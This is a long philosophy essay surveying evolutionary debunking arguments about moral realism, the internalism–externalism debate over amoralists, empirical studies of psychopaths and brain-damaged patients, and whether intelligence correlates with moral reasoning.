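Debra Lieberman's findings about siblings suggest that people condemn incest partly because of an inherited aversion. Someone who learns this about her own judgment may wonder whether she still has a good reason to hold it. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, adapt an example from Richard Joyce to explain the worry. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, and one species of baobab does come from Australia. But the pill would have given you the belief whether or not it was true, so you aren't entitled to it until you have checked.

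According to an *evolutionary debunking argument*, a moral belief loses its support because natural selection would have produced it whether or not it was true. Some philosophers direct such arguments at all moral beliefs, and others only at beliefs they already distrust.

### Street's dilemma

The best-known argument against the whole of morality, as realists understand it, comes from Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*:

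1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
2. Realists think that truths about value don't depend on what anyone values, so they have to say how selection's influence is related to those truths.
3. If there is no relation, only a remarkable coincidence could have made most of our value judgements true.
4. If there is a relation, selection must have favoured ancestors who could grasp truths about value.
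5. But there is a better scientific explanation of what people value, and it doesn't mention such truths.
6. So realists must either accept that most of our value judgements are probably wrong or rely on bad science. We should reject realism instead.

Street supports the first step by pointing out that people nearly everywhere think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that a kindness deserves a kindness in return. People could have thought the opposite, but those who did would have left few descendants. She claims that selection worked on simple tendencies, like the pull a bird feels towards feeding its chicks, rather than on complete judgements. These tendencies later influenced what people judged. If we had evolved more like lions, she says, men might often feel that the situation called for killing another man's children, and the mothers might not hold it against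 them. Darwin similarly argued that if people were raised under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

To illustrate the third step, Street imagines someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. He might get there, but only by luck.

The fifth step compares two explanations. Realists can say that people came to believe they should return favours because it is true and grasping such truths helped them survive. Street says that the belief worked more like the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot surface. It linked a situation to a useful response, and people who made the link did better whether or not the belief was true. Her explanation is simpler, because it needs no independent truths about value. It is also clearer, because it is easy to see how noticing a predator helped an ancestor survive but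 hard to see how noticing a truth about value would have. And it explains beliefs that realists would rather not call true, such as people's tendency to think that outsiders deserve worse treatment than members of their own group. Selection could have favoured this because members of the group were more likely to be relatives or to return a favour.

Some realists avoid the problem by holding that selection could track moral truths. Sterelny and Fraser argue that moral facts are facts about cooperation and what supports or undermines it, so people who got those facts right would have dealt with each other more successfully. They claim that this only partly vindicates moral thinking, since other pressures also shaped it. Street has objected to a similar theory by David Copp, arguing that we find it plausible only because we evolved to value cooperation. Another difficulty is that people can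 cooperate well in doing something terrible, such as running a slave plantation, and explaining why that is wrong seems to require more than facts about cooperation.

Street herself thinks that people have plenty of moral knowledge. In her view, truths about value depend on what people value, so it is no coincidence that the two match. She therefore has to accept that a Caligula whose values are perfectly coherent makes no mistake.

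### Joyce's argument

Joyce draws a more sceptical conclusion from a similar history. A lecture handout, *The Evolutionary Argument for Nihilism* (2022), sets out his reasoning roughly like this:

1. We evolved to make moral judgements because doing so helped our ancestors to reproduce.
2. It would have helped them even if the judgements weren't true.
3. So we would have evolved to make moral judgements whether or not they were true.
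4. So our moral judgements are unjustified.

Joyce supports the last step with the case of John, who is paranoid and believes that Sally is out to get him. He would believe this whatever she did. Once we know that, his belief gives us no reason to suspect her.

Suppose a woman believes that she ought to feed her children. Street thinks she can know this, because it follows from things she values on reflection. Joyce thinks the evolutionary history of such beliefs leaves her without a justification for it. He once argued that moral judgements are also probably false, but this required a separate argument that there are no moral demands on anyone, which would make the evolutionary argument unnecessary. In *Irrealism and the Genealogy of Morals*, Joyce (2013) describes the most promising debunking argument as a modest one that shifts the burden of proof. The woman would then have to support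 her belief, which she may be able to do.

Street's and Joyce's arguments both depend on disputed biology. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* casts doubt on the evolutionary histories they propose. Cecilia Heyes believes that people learn normative thinking from each other, and if she is right, selection's influence is less direct than either argument requires. These objections give realists only a limited defence, because if culture gave people their moral beliefs for reasons unrelated to truth, realists would still have to explain why those beliefs are mostly right.

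### Enoch's third factor

David Enoch, a moral realist, denies that realists have to choose between coincidence and tracking. Two clocks can agree without either affecting the other if the same person set them both, and Enoch suggests that moral beliefs and moral truths are connected in a similar way. He assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection favoured beliefs that helped people survive, such as the belief that parents should feed their children. If survival is good, then feeding children is good, so the belief is true. Philosophers call this a *third-factor* reply because a third fact, that feeding children helps them survive, explains both the belief and its truth.

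The usual objection is that Enoch begs the question. He relies on the belief that survival is good, which is the kind of belief selection would have given him. One of Darwin's intelligent bees could similarly argue that a strong hive is good, that selection made bees think they should kill their brothers because this strengthened the hive, and that this belief is therefore likely to be true. It is hard to see why Enoch's argument should reassure us if hers shouldn't reassure her.

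Enoch can reply that people always have to use a faculty when they check it. Nobody can show that eyesight is reliable without looking at something. Katzke reports the philosopher Katia Vavova's view that the real dispute is over whether people may use "obvious" truths about value to correct for evolution's influence. Enoch's reply is available if they may. But a rule against using such truths also seems to forbid using eyesight to defend eyesight, and hardly any belief will survive that. Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, argues that debunkers need a rule requiring independent support for a belief under suspicion. They then have to explain why the rule applies to morality and not to everything else.

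Enoch's reply shows that a realist can consistently hold that our moral beliefs are mostly true, but it gives someone who already doubts those beliefs no reason to accept them. It also works better for some beliefs than for others. Selection favoured whatever left more descendants, which may have included contempt for outsiders and the abduction of their women. Enoch must say that people can correct beliefs that endorse such things by reasoning from better ones, so his reply requires that people have enough good beliefs to start from.

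### The comparison with mathematics

Natural selection also shaped people's ability to count, but nobody concludes that arithmetic is a delusion. The handout uses this example to show why Joyce needs his second step. Suppose two lions walk behind a rock and one comes out. A man who thinks that two minus one is zero will walk over and be killed, so people survive by getting the sum right. Joyce can say that morality is different, because believing in a duty to share could make a man a reliable partner even if there were no duties.

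Justin Clarke-Doane has questioned this contrast. A lion went behind the rock, then a different lion did, and only one of them came out. The man dies because a lion is still there, and the danger can be described without mentioning numbers. So selection might have favoured the same sums even if there were no mathematical truths of the kind that realists believe in. If so, mathematical realists have the same problem as moral realists. In *Debunking and Dispensability*, Clarke-Doane asks how we could lose our justification for a belief merely because it can be explained without assuming that it is true.

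Basic moral and mathematical truths are also alike in that, if they are true at all, it seems they could not have been false. It is as hard to say what our ancestors would have believed if torture had been fine as it is to say what they would have believed if two and two had made five. *Modal Security* (Clarke-Doane and Baras, 2019) discusses a principle that builds on this. Roughly, information about where a belief came from undermines it only by giving the person reason to doubt either that she would have given it up had it been false or that she couldn't easily have been wrong. Suppose it is a necessary truth that parents should look after their children, and selection made it almost inevitable that they would think so. Then they could hardly have been mistaken, and learning about selection gives them no reason to think they could have been.

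But suppose a hypnotist makes a man believe that 7,919 is a prime number. The belief couldn't have been false, and the man was bound to form it because the hypnotist was always going to choose that number. He should still check it when he finds out about the hypnotist. Korman and Locke (2023), in *Modal Security and Evolutionary Debunking*, argue that some versions of the principle are too strong because they can't accommodate clear cases of undermining. A defender of the principle could say that the man should check because, for all he knows, the hypnotist implants false beliefs. But a moral realist who has just learned about selection seems to be in much the same position.

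Philosophers now discuss this reply and Enoch's more than any others. In *Explanationism vs Modalism in Debunking (and Theory Choice)*, Bhogal counts two main strands of response, the first of which is third-factor replies. Bhogal also traces many debunking arguments to the thought that a match between moral beliefs and independent moral truths would be a striking coincidence. The hypnotised man illustrates why this thought is hard to dismiss. He wants to know why his belief should be *true*, and telling him that he was bound to hold it doesn't answer that question.

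### Reflection and its standards

Thomas Nagel and William FitzPatrick dispute an earlier step in the argument, the claim that selection has influenced everything people value. Selection gave people brains suited to hunting and gathering, and some people used them to work out quantum theory. Believing it would have given their ancestors no advantage. Physicists believe it because they found good reasons to, and perhaps people can find good reasons for moral beliefs too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who thinks human trafficking is wrong because it causes terrible suffering and violates its victims' rights. If those features do make it wrong, she may believe it is wrong because she understands why. Likewise, a few intelligent hive-bees might question whether they really had to kill their brothers.

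Street anticipated this. She says reflection means testing some value judgements against others, so if selection distorted all of them, people are only checking distorted judgements against other distorted judgements. McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, also argues that moral reflection isn't autonomous. A man prejudiced against foreigners could make his opinions more consistent by extending the prejudice to the one foreigner he likes. An objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that Street has assumed what she needs to show. If moral truths exist, people may have grasped some of them by thinking, in which case selection didn't distort all their judgements.

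People's everyday ideas about motion are often wrong. Many expect a moving object to stop unless something keeps pushing it, and physicists learned better by doing experiments. *Evolutionary Debunking and the Folk/Theoretical Distinction* (2024) applies this difference between folk and theoretical judgements to ethics, to work out which moral judgements evolution undermines. The comparison with physics is too favourable to ethics, though, because a moral philosopher can't do an experiment to find out whether promises matter for their own sake.

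Street's own example of outsiders partly supports her opponents. She says that many people have come to reject the idea that outsiders deserve less, so they have overruled a tendency that selection favoured. Street can answer that they did so through sympathy or a sense of fairness, which also evolved. She may well be right, but if she can always find an evolved feeling behind whatever people conclude, her claim becomes as hard to test as Hume's claim about calm passions.

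She also asks where an ability to discover independent moral truths could have come from. She thinks it would have to be as specialised as the eye, and that nothing so complex arises as a by-product. FitzPatrick answers that people need only general reasoning and the concept of what one ought to do to discover such truths. This plausibly explains how they get from one moral belief to another, but less plausibly where they get the first ones.

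### Whether the argument undermines itself

Selection also shaped the eyes and brains that biologists use to study selection. If an evolutionary origin were enough to discredit a belief, it would discredit the belief in evolution, which the argument relies on as a premise.

Street has a good answer for perception. The best explanation of why people believe a predator is nearby usually includes the predator. Creatures that saw tigers where there were none, and missed the real ones, did badly. So the argument doesn't extend to ordinary beliefs about the physical world, from which people built biology.

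It is harder to protect beliefs about what counts as a good reason to believe something. Street prefers her explanation of human values partly because it is simpler, but the assumption that simplicity is a reason to believe an explanation is also a judgement about reasons. Another handout, *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), records the common response that if her argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief, which most people find far harder to give up. Street could accept this and say that reasons for belief also depend on us. But then creatures who didn't care about simplicity or evidence might have no reason to accept her argument, or Darwin's theory.

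Recent work has focused on this gap between how a belief arose and whether anyone should hold it. Guzmán (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Evolutionary Debunking*, grants the evolutionary history but finds the challenge narrower than its defenders claim. He argues that they judge beliefs by their causes without enough philosophical argument to connect the two. *Three Problems for the Evolutionary Debunking Argument* similarly argues that debunkers have to assume or establish their conclusion beforehand. Each side therefore accuses the other of begging the question, with some justification. Someone already confident that cruelty is wrong can reconcile that belief with evolution, but Enoch's argument won't provide moral beliefs to a person who has none.

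### Harm up close

Joshua Greene and Peter Singer use evolution to discredit only some moral beliefs. Most people refuse to push the man in the footbridge case, though they would pull the lever in the switch case. Greene and Singer think the refusal comes from an evolved aversion. For nearly all of human history, people could attack each other only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling, so a strong aversion to doing that had time to evolve, but an aversion to pulling levers did not. They argue that killing with one's hands is morally no different from killing with a lever, so we should distrust the aversion and decide by the number of lives saved.

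A variation of the footbridge case tests this. The large man stands on a trapdoor, and a bystander can flip a switch to drop him in front of the trolley. In 2009 Greene's team found that about 60% of people approved of this, compared with about 30% who approved of pushing him. Much of the reluctance therefore seems to come from the use of physical force. But usually more than 80% approve in the ordinary switch case, so many people apparently still object to the trapdoor even though it involves no contact. One likely reason is that it uses the man's body to stop the trolley. An alarm about close-range violence doesn't explain that objection, and even if it did, the objection might still be a good one.

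In 2009 the philosopher Selim Berker argued that the science contributes almost nothing to Greene's argument. Brain scans and evolutionary history might show that people respond to whether a killing is up close, but not that this is morally irrelevant. If Greene and Singer know that it is, they know it by thinking about cases, as their opponents do. Evolution presumably also helped shape the intuition that five deaths are worse than one, which Greene and Singer rely on.

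Berker is right that no experiment can supply the moral premise, but people can still learn about themselves from experiments. Suppose a woman says she objects to using people as a means, and then finds that she objects to pushing a man in front of a trolley but not to dropping him there through a trapdoor. By her own standards, physical contact shouldn't have made the difference. She has learned that her verdict didn't come from her principle, and she has to revise one of them.

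### Whether impartial benevolence escapes

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer have used selective debunking to settle Sidgwick's conflict between egoism and impartial benevolence. They keep his tests of careful reflection and agreement among careful thinkers, and add that neither evolution nor anything else unrelated to truth should plausibly explain the intuition. They think egoism fails this last test. Selection would obviously make people look after themselves, and Hamilton's rule explains why they favour their families. But a stranger's relatedness, r, is close to 0, so r × b is also close to 0, even when the benefit, b, is large. Selection should therefore work against helping a stranger unless he is likely to return the favour or someone is watching. De Lazari-Radek and Singer conclude that people who think a stranger's good matters as much as their own probably reached that view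 by reason.

FitzPatrick shows that it is easy to tell an evolutionary story about benevolence too. Early humans lived in small groups and met few outsiders, so a fairly indiscriminate sympathy would have done them little harm and might have been simpler for selection to produce than a carefully targeted one. Today that sympathy extends to the many strangers we encounter, where it is no longer adaptive. Utilitarians then apply it consistently and arrive at concern for everyone. This story may be false, but so may the one about egoism. If a possible explanation is enough to discredit partiality, it also discredits benevolence. If de Lazari-Radek and Singer answer that utilitarians also found good reasons for their view, people who believe in special duties to their families can say the same.

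Guy Kahane raises the further problem that the principle of benevolence requires people to give everyone's good equal weight but doesn't specify what is good. Without some belief about that, even an impartial person wouldn't know how to help anyone. Utilitarians usually say that pleasure is good and pain is bad, but the belief that pain is bad has one of the most obvious evolutionary explanations of any belief, since animals that didn't mind injury tended to die young.

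A utilitarian can reply that people learn that pain is bad by being in pain, without having to infer it. Street doubts that this experience reveals a truth independent of our attitudes. She suggests that a sensation is a pain only if the creature feeling it wants it to stop, and mentions patients who said after surgery or drugs that they had the same sensation as before but no longer minded it. If she is right, the badness of pain depends on an attitude that selection gave us. A realist could agree that pain involves minding a sensation and still insist that anyone in pain has a reason to stop it, whatever he thinks about reasons. But a mother may feel just as directly that her own child has a special claim on her. A utilitarian who trusts the experience of pain despite its evolutionary history would have to explain why she can't trust this feeling too.

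## Can someone judge an act wrong and not care?

Philosophers disagree about whether someone could judge an act wrong and not mind doing it, in the way that some patients feel pain without minding it. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir imagines a man called Patrick, who could help a politically persecuted stranger without any apparent risk. A woman who has taken a risk to help such a stranger tells him he is morally obliged to help. He agrees with her, says he can't be bothered, and never shows regret.

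Patrick seems to be an amoralist. Externalists use cases like his against internalism:

1. If internalism is true, anyone who sincerely judges that he ought to do something has some motive to do it.
2. Patrick sincerely judges that he ought to help.
3. He has no motive to help.
4. So internalism is false.

Internalists say that judgement and motive *must* go together, so one possible exception would prove them wrong, even a fictional one like Patrick. They usually answer that Patrick hasn't really made a moral judgement.

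### What the amoralist means

R. M. Hare thought that amoralists use moral words in an "inverted commas" sense. When an amoralist says that he ought to help, he means only that helping is what people call right. An atheist can similarly say that a church is holy and a car park isn't, without believing that anything is holy.

Some people who call an act wrong without caring surely mean only that others call it wrong, but not every amoralist has to mean this. Suppose a man works out for himself that eating octopus is wrong, argues with friends who disagree, and then orders it without a qualm. He can't be reporting what others call wrong, because the people around him don't call it that.

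Michael Smith says that amoralists try to make moral judgements but fail. He compares them with someone blind from birth who uses a machine to name colours and never makes a mistake. Many people would say that she doesn't fully grasp what "red" means. The comparison works only if motivation is as essential to grasping "wrong" as sight is to grasping "red", which externalists deny.

Bromwich gives a more cautious reply in *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism*. She borrows Tyler Burge's example of a man, whom she calls Albert, who can pick out sofas as well as anyone. Albert has come to believe that sofas are works of art or religious objects, and that most would collapse if people sat on them. He applies the word correctly without understanding it. So Patrick's ability to pick out wrong acts doesn't prove that he understands what wrongness is.

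It doesn't prove that he fails to understand it either, and Bromwich doesn't claim it does. She accepts that Albert has a strange theory about sofas, whereas Patrick may say nothing strange about morality. If Patrick can explain why persecution is unjust and answer objections, it is hard to say what he has failed to understand, unless understanding includes the motive.

### Internalism with conditions

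Other internalists defend a weaker claim, *conditional internalism*, which holds that a moral judgement motivates anyone who meets some further condition, such as being psychologically normal. Smith's condition is practical rationality, so a person who judges an act right either has some motive to do it or is to that extent irrational. This allows for people who have lost the motive through depression or weakness of will, but it still rules out a fully rational Patrick.

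Smith supports this by considering what happens when people change their minds. Suppose Jones thinks abortion is wrong and protests outside a clinic, until Thomson convinces her that it is permissible. We would expect Jones to stop protesting. Smith thinks an externalist can explain this only by saying that Jones has a general desire to do whatever is right. He calls that desire a fetish, because good people care directly about justice and their friends' welfare, not just because it is right to care about them.

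Svavarsdóttir answers that a good person can have both a general desire to be moral and a direct concern for others. She may at first help someone because she wants to be moral, and then come to care about helping for its own sake. This seems right. For example, a man who gives up meat out of duty may find a year later that he cares about the pigs themselves.

Conditional internalism also needs an independent account of rationality. In *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003), Adina Roskies argues that the internalist claim is either too weak to be interesting or false. If being practically rational just means wanting to do what one judges best, the claim is true by definition. Smith offered a fuller account, but it relied on the convergence argument, which he has since given up.

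A healthy person's motives can also fade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who works for the sick and poor for 20 years because she thinks she ought to. She then decides that she has done enough and loses the motive, but she isn't depressed and still sincerely thinks she ought to do the work. *Deferred internalism* allows for this case because it requires only that related moral judgements came with a motive, as her earlier ones did. In one version, the related judgements can be those of other people in the community. But then even Patrick can make moral judgements, as long as his neighbours' judgements usually motivate them, so externalists have little left to object to.

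### Why each side accuses the other of begging the question

If researchers found a real Patrick, an externalist would cite what he said as evidence that he had made a moral judgement, while an internalist would cite his indifference as evidence that he hadn't. Each would be interpreting him using their own view of moral judgement.

Svavarsdóttir thinks that internalists carry the burden of proof because they rule out one reasonable explanation of Patrick's behaviour before looking at the evidence. Bromwich replies that externalists do the same. In Bromwich's example, Patrick's twin sister, Patricia, agrees that she ought to help and then helps, and externalists must rule out in advance that her judgement was bound to motivate her. Bromwich is right that both sides exclude something, but internalism is the riskier claim because a single real amoralist would refute it. Externalists can accept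 any number of people like Patricia, as long as each of them might have failed to care.

In a study that the philosopher Jesse Prinz cites, people read about two marijuana smokers. One says that smoking it is wrong but feels no guilt and doesn't mind when others do it. The other says that it isn't wrong but feels guilty and thinks badly of other smokers. Most people thought that only the second smoker really believed it was wrong. So people seem to trust feelings more than words when they decide what someone believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the study shows only what most people think moral judgement is, and they may be wrong.

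### Whether psychopaths can tell moral rules from conventions

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose signs include superficial charm, lack of empathy and guilt, dishonesty and poor impulse control. Clinicians usually assess it in offenders by interviewing them and reading their records, while studies of the general public use questionnaires. Philosophers have often treated psychopaths as real-life amoralists, people who judge an act wrong and do not care.

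Much of the debate goes back to a test for children. As Levy explains in *Psychopaths and blame* (2014), children as young as three say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that hitting someone is wrong whatever the teacher says. They distinguish rules that depend on authority from rules that don't. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair put similar questions to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in British secure hospitals. The psychopaths failed to make the distinction. Surprisingly, they tended to say that *every* breach would be wrong, whoever allowed it.

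Blair thought the psychopathic offenders he studied couldn't see what made hitting different from talking in class because they didn't care about victims' suffering. But they may also have condemned everything to sound reformed and improve their chances of release.

In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) changed the test to make this strategy useless. They told 109 offenders that half the acts on a list were wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asked the offenders to identify those acts. Total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well the offenders did, but intelligence and some of the individual traits that make up psychopathy helped to predict it. The researchers concluded there was too little evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

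An internalist could reply that Hare's amoralist would also pass this test, because he knows what other people call wrong. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study in which some American online workers said whether they personally found an action acceptable, and others said whether society would. If people with psychopathic traits differ from others only in how well they understand society's standards, their answers should be equally unusual in both groups. The results suggested that they differ in both their understanding and their own standards. But people who know society's standards and reject them aren't amoralists, because an amoralist has to agree that the act is wrong.

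### Whether psychopaths know and don't care

The title of Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser's *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010) states the externalist's conclusion. They tested 14 psychopathic offenders and 23 other offenders at a Dutch forensic hospital, along with 35 healthy men. The psychopaths showed no significant rise in the hormone cortisol after a stressful task, unlike the other two groups, which fits the idea that their emotions are unusually flat. Everyone then answered yes or no to 21 dilemmas like the trolley cases. All three groups accepted harm at a distance more often than harm through physical contact, and their answers did not differ significantly from one another.

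The study by Cima and colleagues is weaker evidence than its title suggests. It included only 14 psychopaths, so it could easily have missed a real difference, and in four of the dilemmas about saving other people, the psychopaths said yes more often by 20 to 40 percentage points. The researchers also asked participants whether they would do the act, not whether it would be wrong. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (2013) reports that people can answer these two questions differently. The dilemmas also didn't measure how much anyone cared. The researchers inferred from psychopaths' crimes that they don't care, but people who care also commit crimes, out of weakness or anger.

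Other studies of dilemmas have had different results. Koenigs, Kruepke and colleagues, in *Utilitarian moral judgment in psychopathy*, found that psychopathic prisoners were more willing than others to sacrifice one person to save several, at least in some kinds of dilemma. The results may differ partly because psychopathy isn't a single trait. In *Rational, emotional, or both?*, different components of psychopathy were associated with opposite answers, so their effects could cancel out in a total score.

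*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies covering 4,376 participants in total. The correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement was 0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. It was 0.18 in published studies and only 0.03 in unpublished ones. Larsen reports that a 2020 review by Larsen, Jalava and Griffiths also found little evidence that psychopaths lack moral judgement.

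Even this small correlation is hard to interpret. Only about a tenth of the participants in the combined studies were offenders or psychiatric patients, and most of the rest were students or members of the public who probably weren't psychopaths. Marshall and colleagues also counted choosing to sacrifice one person as the unusual answer, so a committed utilitarian would appear to have the same deficit.

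The differences are clearer when researchers ask about victims. People with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to harm when they rated how much different considerations mattered to them (a correlation of −0.26). Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found that psychopathic offenders judged accidental harm more leniently than other offenders did. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (2015) argues that standard dilemmas test abstract principles, and reports that psychopathy does affect how people judge frightening someone. So psychopaths may know most of the rules but care less than other people about harm, which is one of the main reasons for them.

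Although films often portray psychopaths as brilliant, a 2019 meta-analysis by Olga Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found a very weak negative correlation between psychopathy and intelligence. In the Dutch study, seven psychopaths had an average IQ of 82 and 13 other offenders averaged 93, but with groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. Intelligence predicted how well offenders sorted the rules, so researchers who don't account for it could mistake low intelligence for moral blindness.

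Externalists hoped to find people with normal moral judgement but no moral motives, and internalists hoped to show that people without moral motives also lack moral judgement. Neither side has found a clear case. Victor Kumar, in *Psychopathy and internalism*, argues that psychopaths have an impaired capacity for moral judgement, but don't lack it entirely. He concludes that they are not counterexamples to internalism, but also that internalism can't explain what is wrong with them. *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* adds the worry that psychopaths lie fluently, so they may say that murder is wrong without judging that it is.

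### Brain damage in adults

Roskies thinks that people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex are better examples. Damage to this region also makes patients more willing to push the man off the footbridge. One patient, E.V.R., was a successful accountant until surgeons removed a brain tumour when he was 35. Afterwards he still did very well on intelligence tests and Kohlberg's dilemmas, but he went into business with a disreputable partner, went bankrupt, and divorced twice.

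Roskies argues that such patients learned what moral words mean before their injuries and still use them normally, so their moral judgements are real. Emotionally charged pictures make most people sweat very slightly, but not these patients. She takes this as a sign that their moral judgements don't motivate them. If she is right, a person can lose moral motivation but keep moral judgement, and the strongest form of internalism is false.

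It isn't clear that the motive has gone. Sweating is a sign of arousal, and a person can be motivated without being aroused, as when they calmly intend to keep a promise. Patients who suffer this damage as adults don't usually become violent. Their moral judgements may still restrain them, or they may behave peacefully out of habit.

*Empirical Work in Moral Psychology* (May, 2012) describes another reply, by Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine. Much of the evidence about these patients' judgements comes from asking what *someone else* should do, as in the story of Heinz and the drug. Internalists are mainly concerned with a person's judgement about what he himself ought to do in his present situation, and some evidence suggests that these patients find such judgements difficult. Their problem may also have little to do with morality. E.V.R., for example, could spend hours choosing a restaurant,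 comparing menus, seating and atmosphere.

This reply weakens the case against internalism without defeating it. Someone who can't decide on a restaurant may also be unable to decide what he ought to do, in which case he has made no judgement that could motivate him. But some of these patients may say firmly that they ought to repay a friend and feel nothing about it. Roskies herself accepts that researchers haven't yet done the best tests.

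### Early injury and learning what "wrong" means

The patients Fair and Fasko describe, who suffered this damage as babies, never learned moral rules. When researchers gave two of them dilemmas like Kohlberg's, they reasoned mostly about how to avoid punishment, as small children do. Patients injured as adults usually score well on the same tests.

The difference resembles that between going blind and being born blind. A woman who loses her sight at 40 still knows what red is and can talk about it as well as before, whereas someone blind from birth has to learn about red in some other way, and may never learn about it fully. Similarly, people may need certain emotional responses to learn what moral words mean, but still be able to use the words after losing those responses. This would be awkward for Smith, because his comparison with blindness would then support treating E.V.R.'s moral judgements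 as real. Deferred internalism fits E.V.R.'s case better, since his earlier judgements presumably did motivate him.

The evidence for this is thin. Only two of the early patients were given the dilemmas, and damage to a baby's brain could disrupt many kinds of learning. Damage in adulthood also changes some moral judgments, since these patients are more willing to push the man off the footbridge. So emotion probably matters for both learning and using moral concepts, but more for learning them.

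Blair's *Neurobiological basis of psychopathy* explains how the learning might work. Many social animals stop attacking when their opponent submits, and Blair thinks that signs of distress have a similar effect on people. If a small boy hits his sister, she cries. Most children find another child's crying unpleasant, so after this has happened several times he dislikes the idea of hitting her. A boy who doesn't mind her crying can still learn that his parents forbid hitting, but he learns it the same way he learns not to talk in class.

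Blair's account predicts that psychopaths will confuse moral rules with conventions, but the larger study by Aharoni and colleagues didn't find that they do. A person may be able to learn from what others say which rules are moral and which are conventions, without the feeling that makes hitting seem different from breaking a convention to most people. If that is enough to understand the difference, Blair's mechanism is only one way to acquire that understanding.

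### Autism and concern for duty

Kennett argued in 2002 that a lack of empathy can't explain why psychopaths are amoral, because it doesn't make autistic people amoral. Many autistic people find it hard to tell what others are thinking and feeling, but some are exceptionally conscientious. They may have to work out by explicit reasoning what other people notice immediately, and they do it because they want to treat people properly. Kennett concluded that moral agency depends less on empathy than on a concern to act for good reasons. She thought this supported Kant against Hume, because Kant's grieving man also does his duty without feeling sympathy.

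A Humean can accept the examples and still say that a concern to act rightly is a desire. The philosopher Victoria McGeer suggested that this concern may grow out of a strong emotional need for order. Kennett's argument counts against the view that only sympathy can make someone moral, but it doesn't show that a person could become moral without caring about anything.

A person can lack empathy by failing to notice that someone is upset, or by noticing and not minding. In 1996 Blair found that autistic children could distinguish moral rules from conventions, even when they did badly on tests of understanding other people's thoughts. Their response to distress may therefore have been intact. If an autistic woman misses the signs that she has hurt a friend and is horrified when he tells her, she lacked information, and thinking harder about other people may help her. A swindler may notice that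 a widower is lonely and use that to win his trust. Understanding people better would only make the swindler more dangerous.

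## Are more intelligent people more moral?

Few people are swindlers, so we can learn little from examples like this about how more and less intelligent people compare on average. Researchers have compared them on how well they reason about moral questions, which moral views they hold, and how they behave. These don't always go together, since someone can argue well about justice and hold humane opinions but never pay their debts.

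### What a correlation could show

A correlation between intelligence and skill in moral reasoning would support only the first of the four claims behind the idea that intelligence makes people moral, the one about the capacity to reason. A correlation between intelligence and particular opinions would support the second claim, about correct judgements, only if there were independent reason to think those opinions correct.

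Correlations between intelligence and conduct are harder to interpret, because intelligence can change what people do without any moral reasoning. A clever woman may get a well-paid job and so never be tempted to shoplift. A weak correlation wouldn't refute the four claims. Suppose each of the four steps from intelligence to conduct had a correlation of 0.5, which is high for psychology, and intelligence affected conduct in no other way. The correlation between intelligence and conduct would then be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.06. If researchers find a much larger correlation, then probably either intelligence also affects conduct in another way or something else affects both.

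### Kohlberg's stages and the Defining Issues Test

Lawrence Kohlberg scored people on the reasons they gave about Heinz and the drug, not on whether they thought he should steal it. Typical reasons at each of his six stages look like this:

| Stage | What matters to the person | A typical reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoiding punishment | He shouldn't steal, because he would go to prison |
| 2 | Getting a good exchange | He should, because she would do the same for him |
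| 3 | Being a good person in others' eyes | He should, because a loving husband would |
| 4 | Keeping law and order | He shouldn't, because everyone has to obey the law |
| 5 | Rights that laws exist to protect | He should, because her right to live matters more than property |
| 6 | Principles anyone could accept | He should, because anyone who might be in her place would agree |

Kohlberg called the last two stages *postconventional*, because people at those stages judge their society's rules rather than just applying them. He thought that logical ability was necessary but not sufficient for reaching the higher stages.

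Interviews take a long time to score, and interviewers rarely found anyone at the top stages. In the 1970s James Rest developed a multiple-choice alternative, the Defining Issues Test. Kohlberg teased Rest and his colleagues that getting moral stages out of ratings was like alchemy. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) argue in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach* that people often can't explain how they reached a judgement, so it is better to see which considerations they recognise as important.

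The test presents a dilemma and a list of questions someone might ask about it, and the person ranks the four most important. First place earns 4 points, second 3, third 2 and fourth 1. Someone who ranks postconventional questions first and third gets 6 of the 10 points for that dilemma, or 60%. The list also includes some meaningless questions that sound impressive, to identify people who choose whatever sounds profound.

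Rest found that scores on the Defining Issues Test usually correlated with measures of intelligence and scholastic ability at between 0.2 and 0.5, which accounts for 4 to 25% of the variation. More intelligent people therefore tend to score higher, but it is less clear what the test measures. Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow (1995), in *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct From Verbal Ability?*, found that adolescents in the top 0.5% for intellectual ability outscored both average adolescents and college freshmen four to five years older. Unless these adolescents were more morally mature than the freshmen, the test must partly reward something else, which Sanders and her colleagues thought was verbal ability. Rest's group replied that scores still predict people's opinions on public issues after researchers account for verbal ability.

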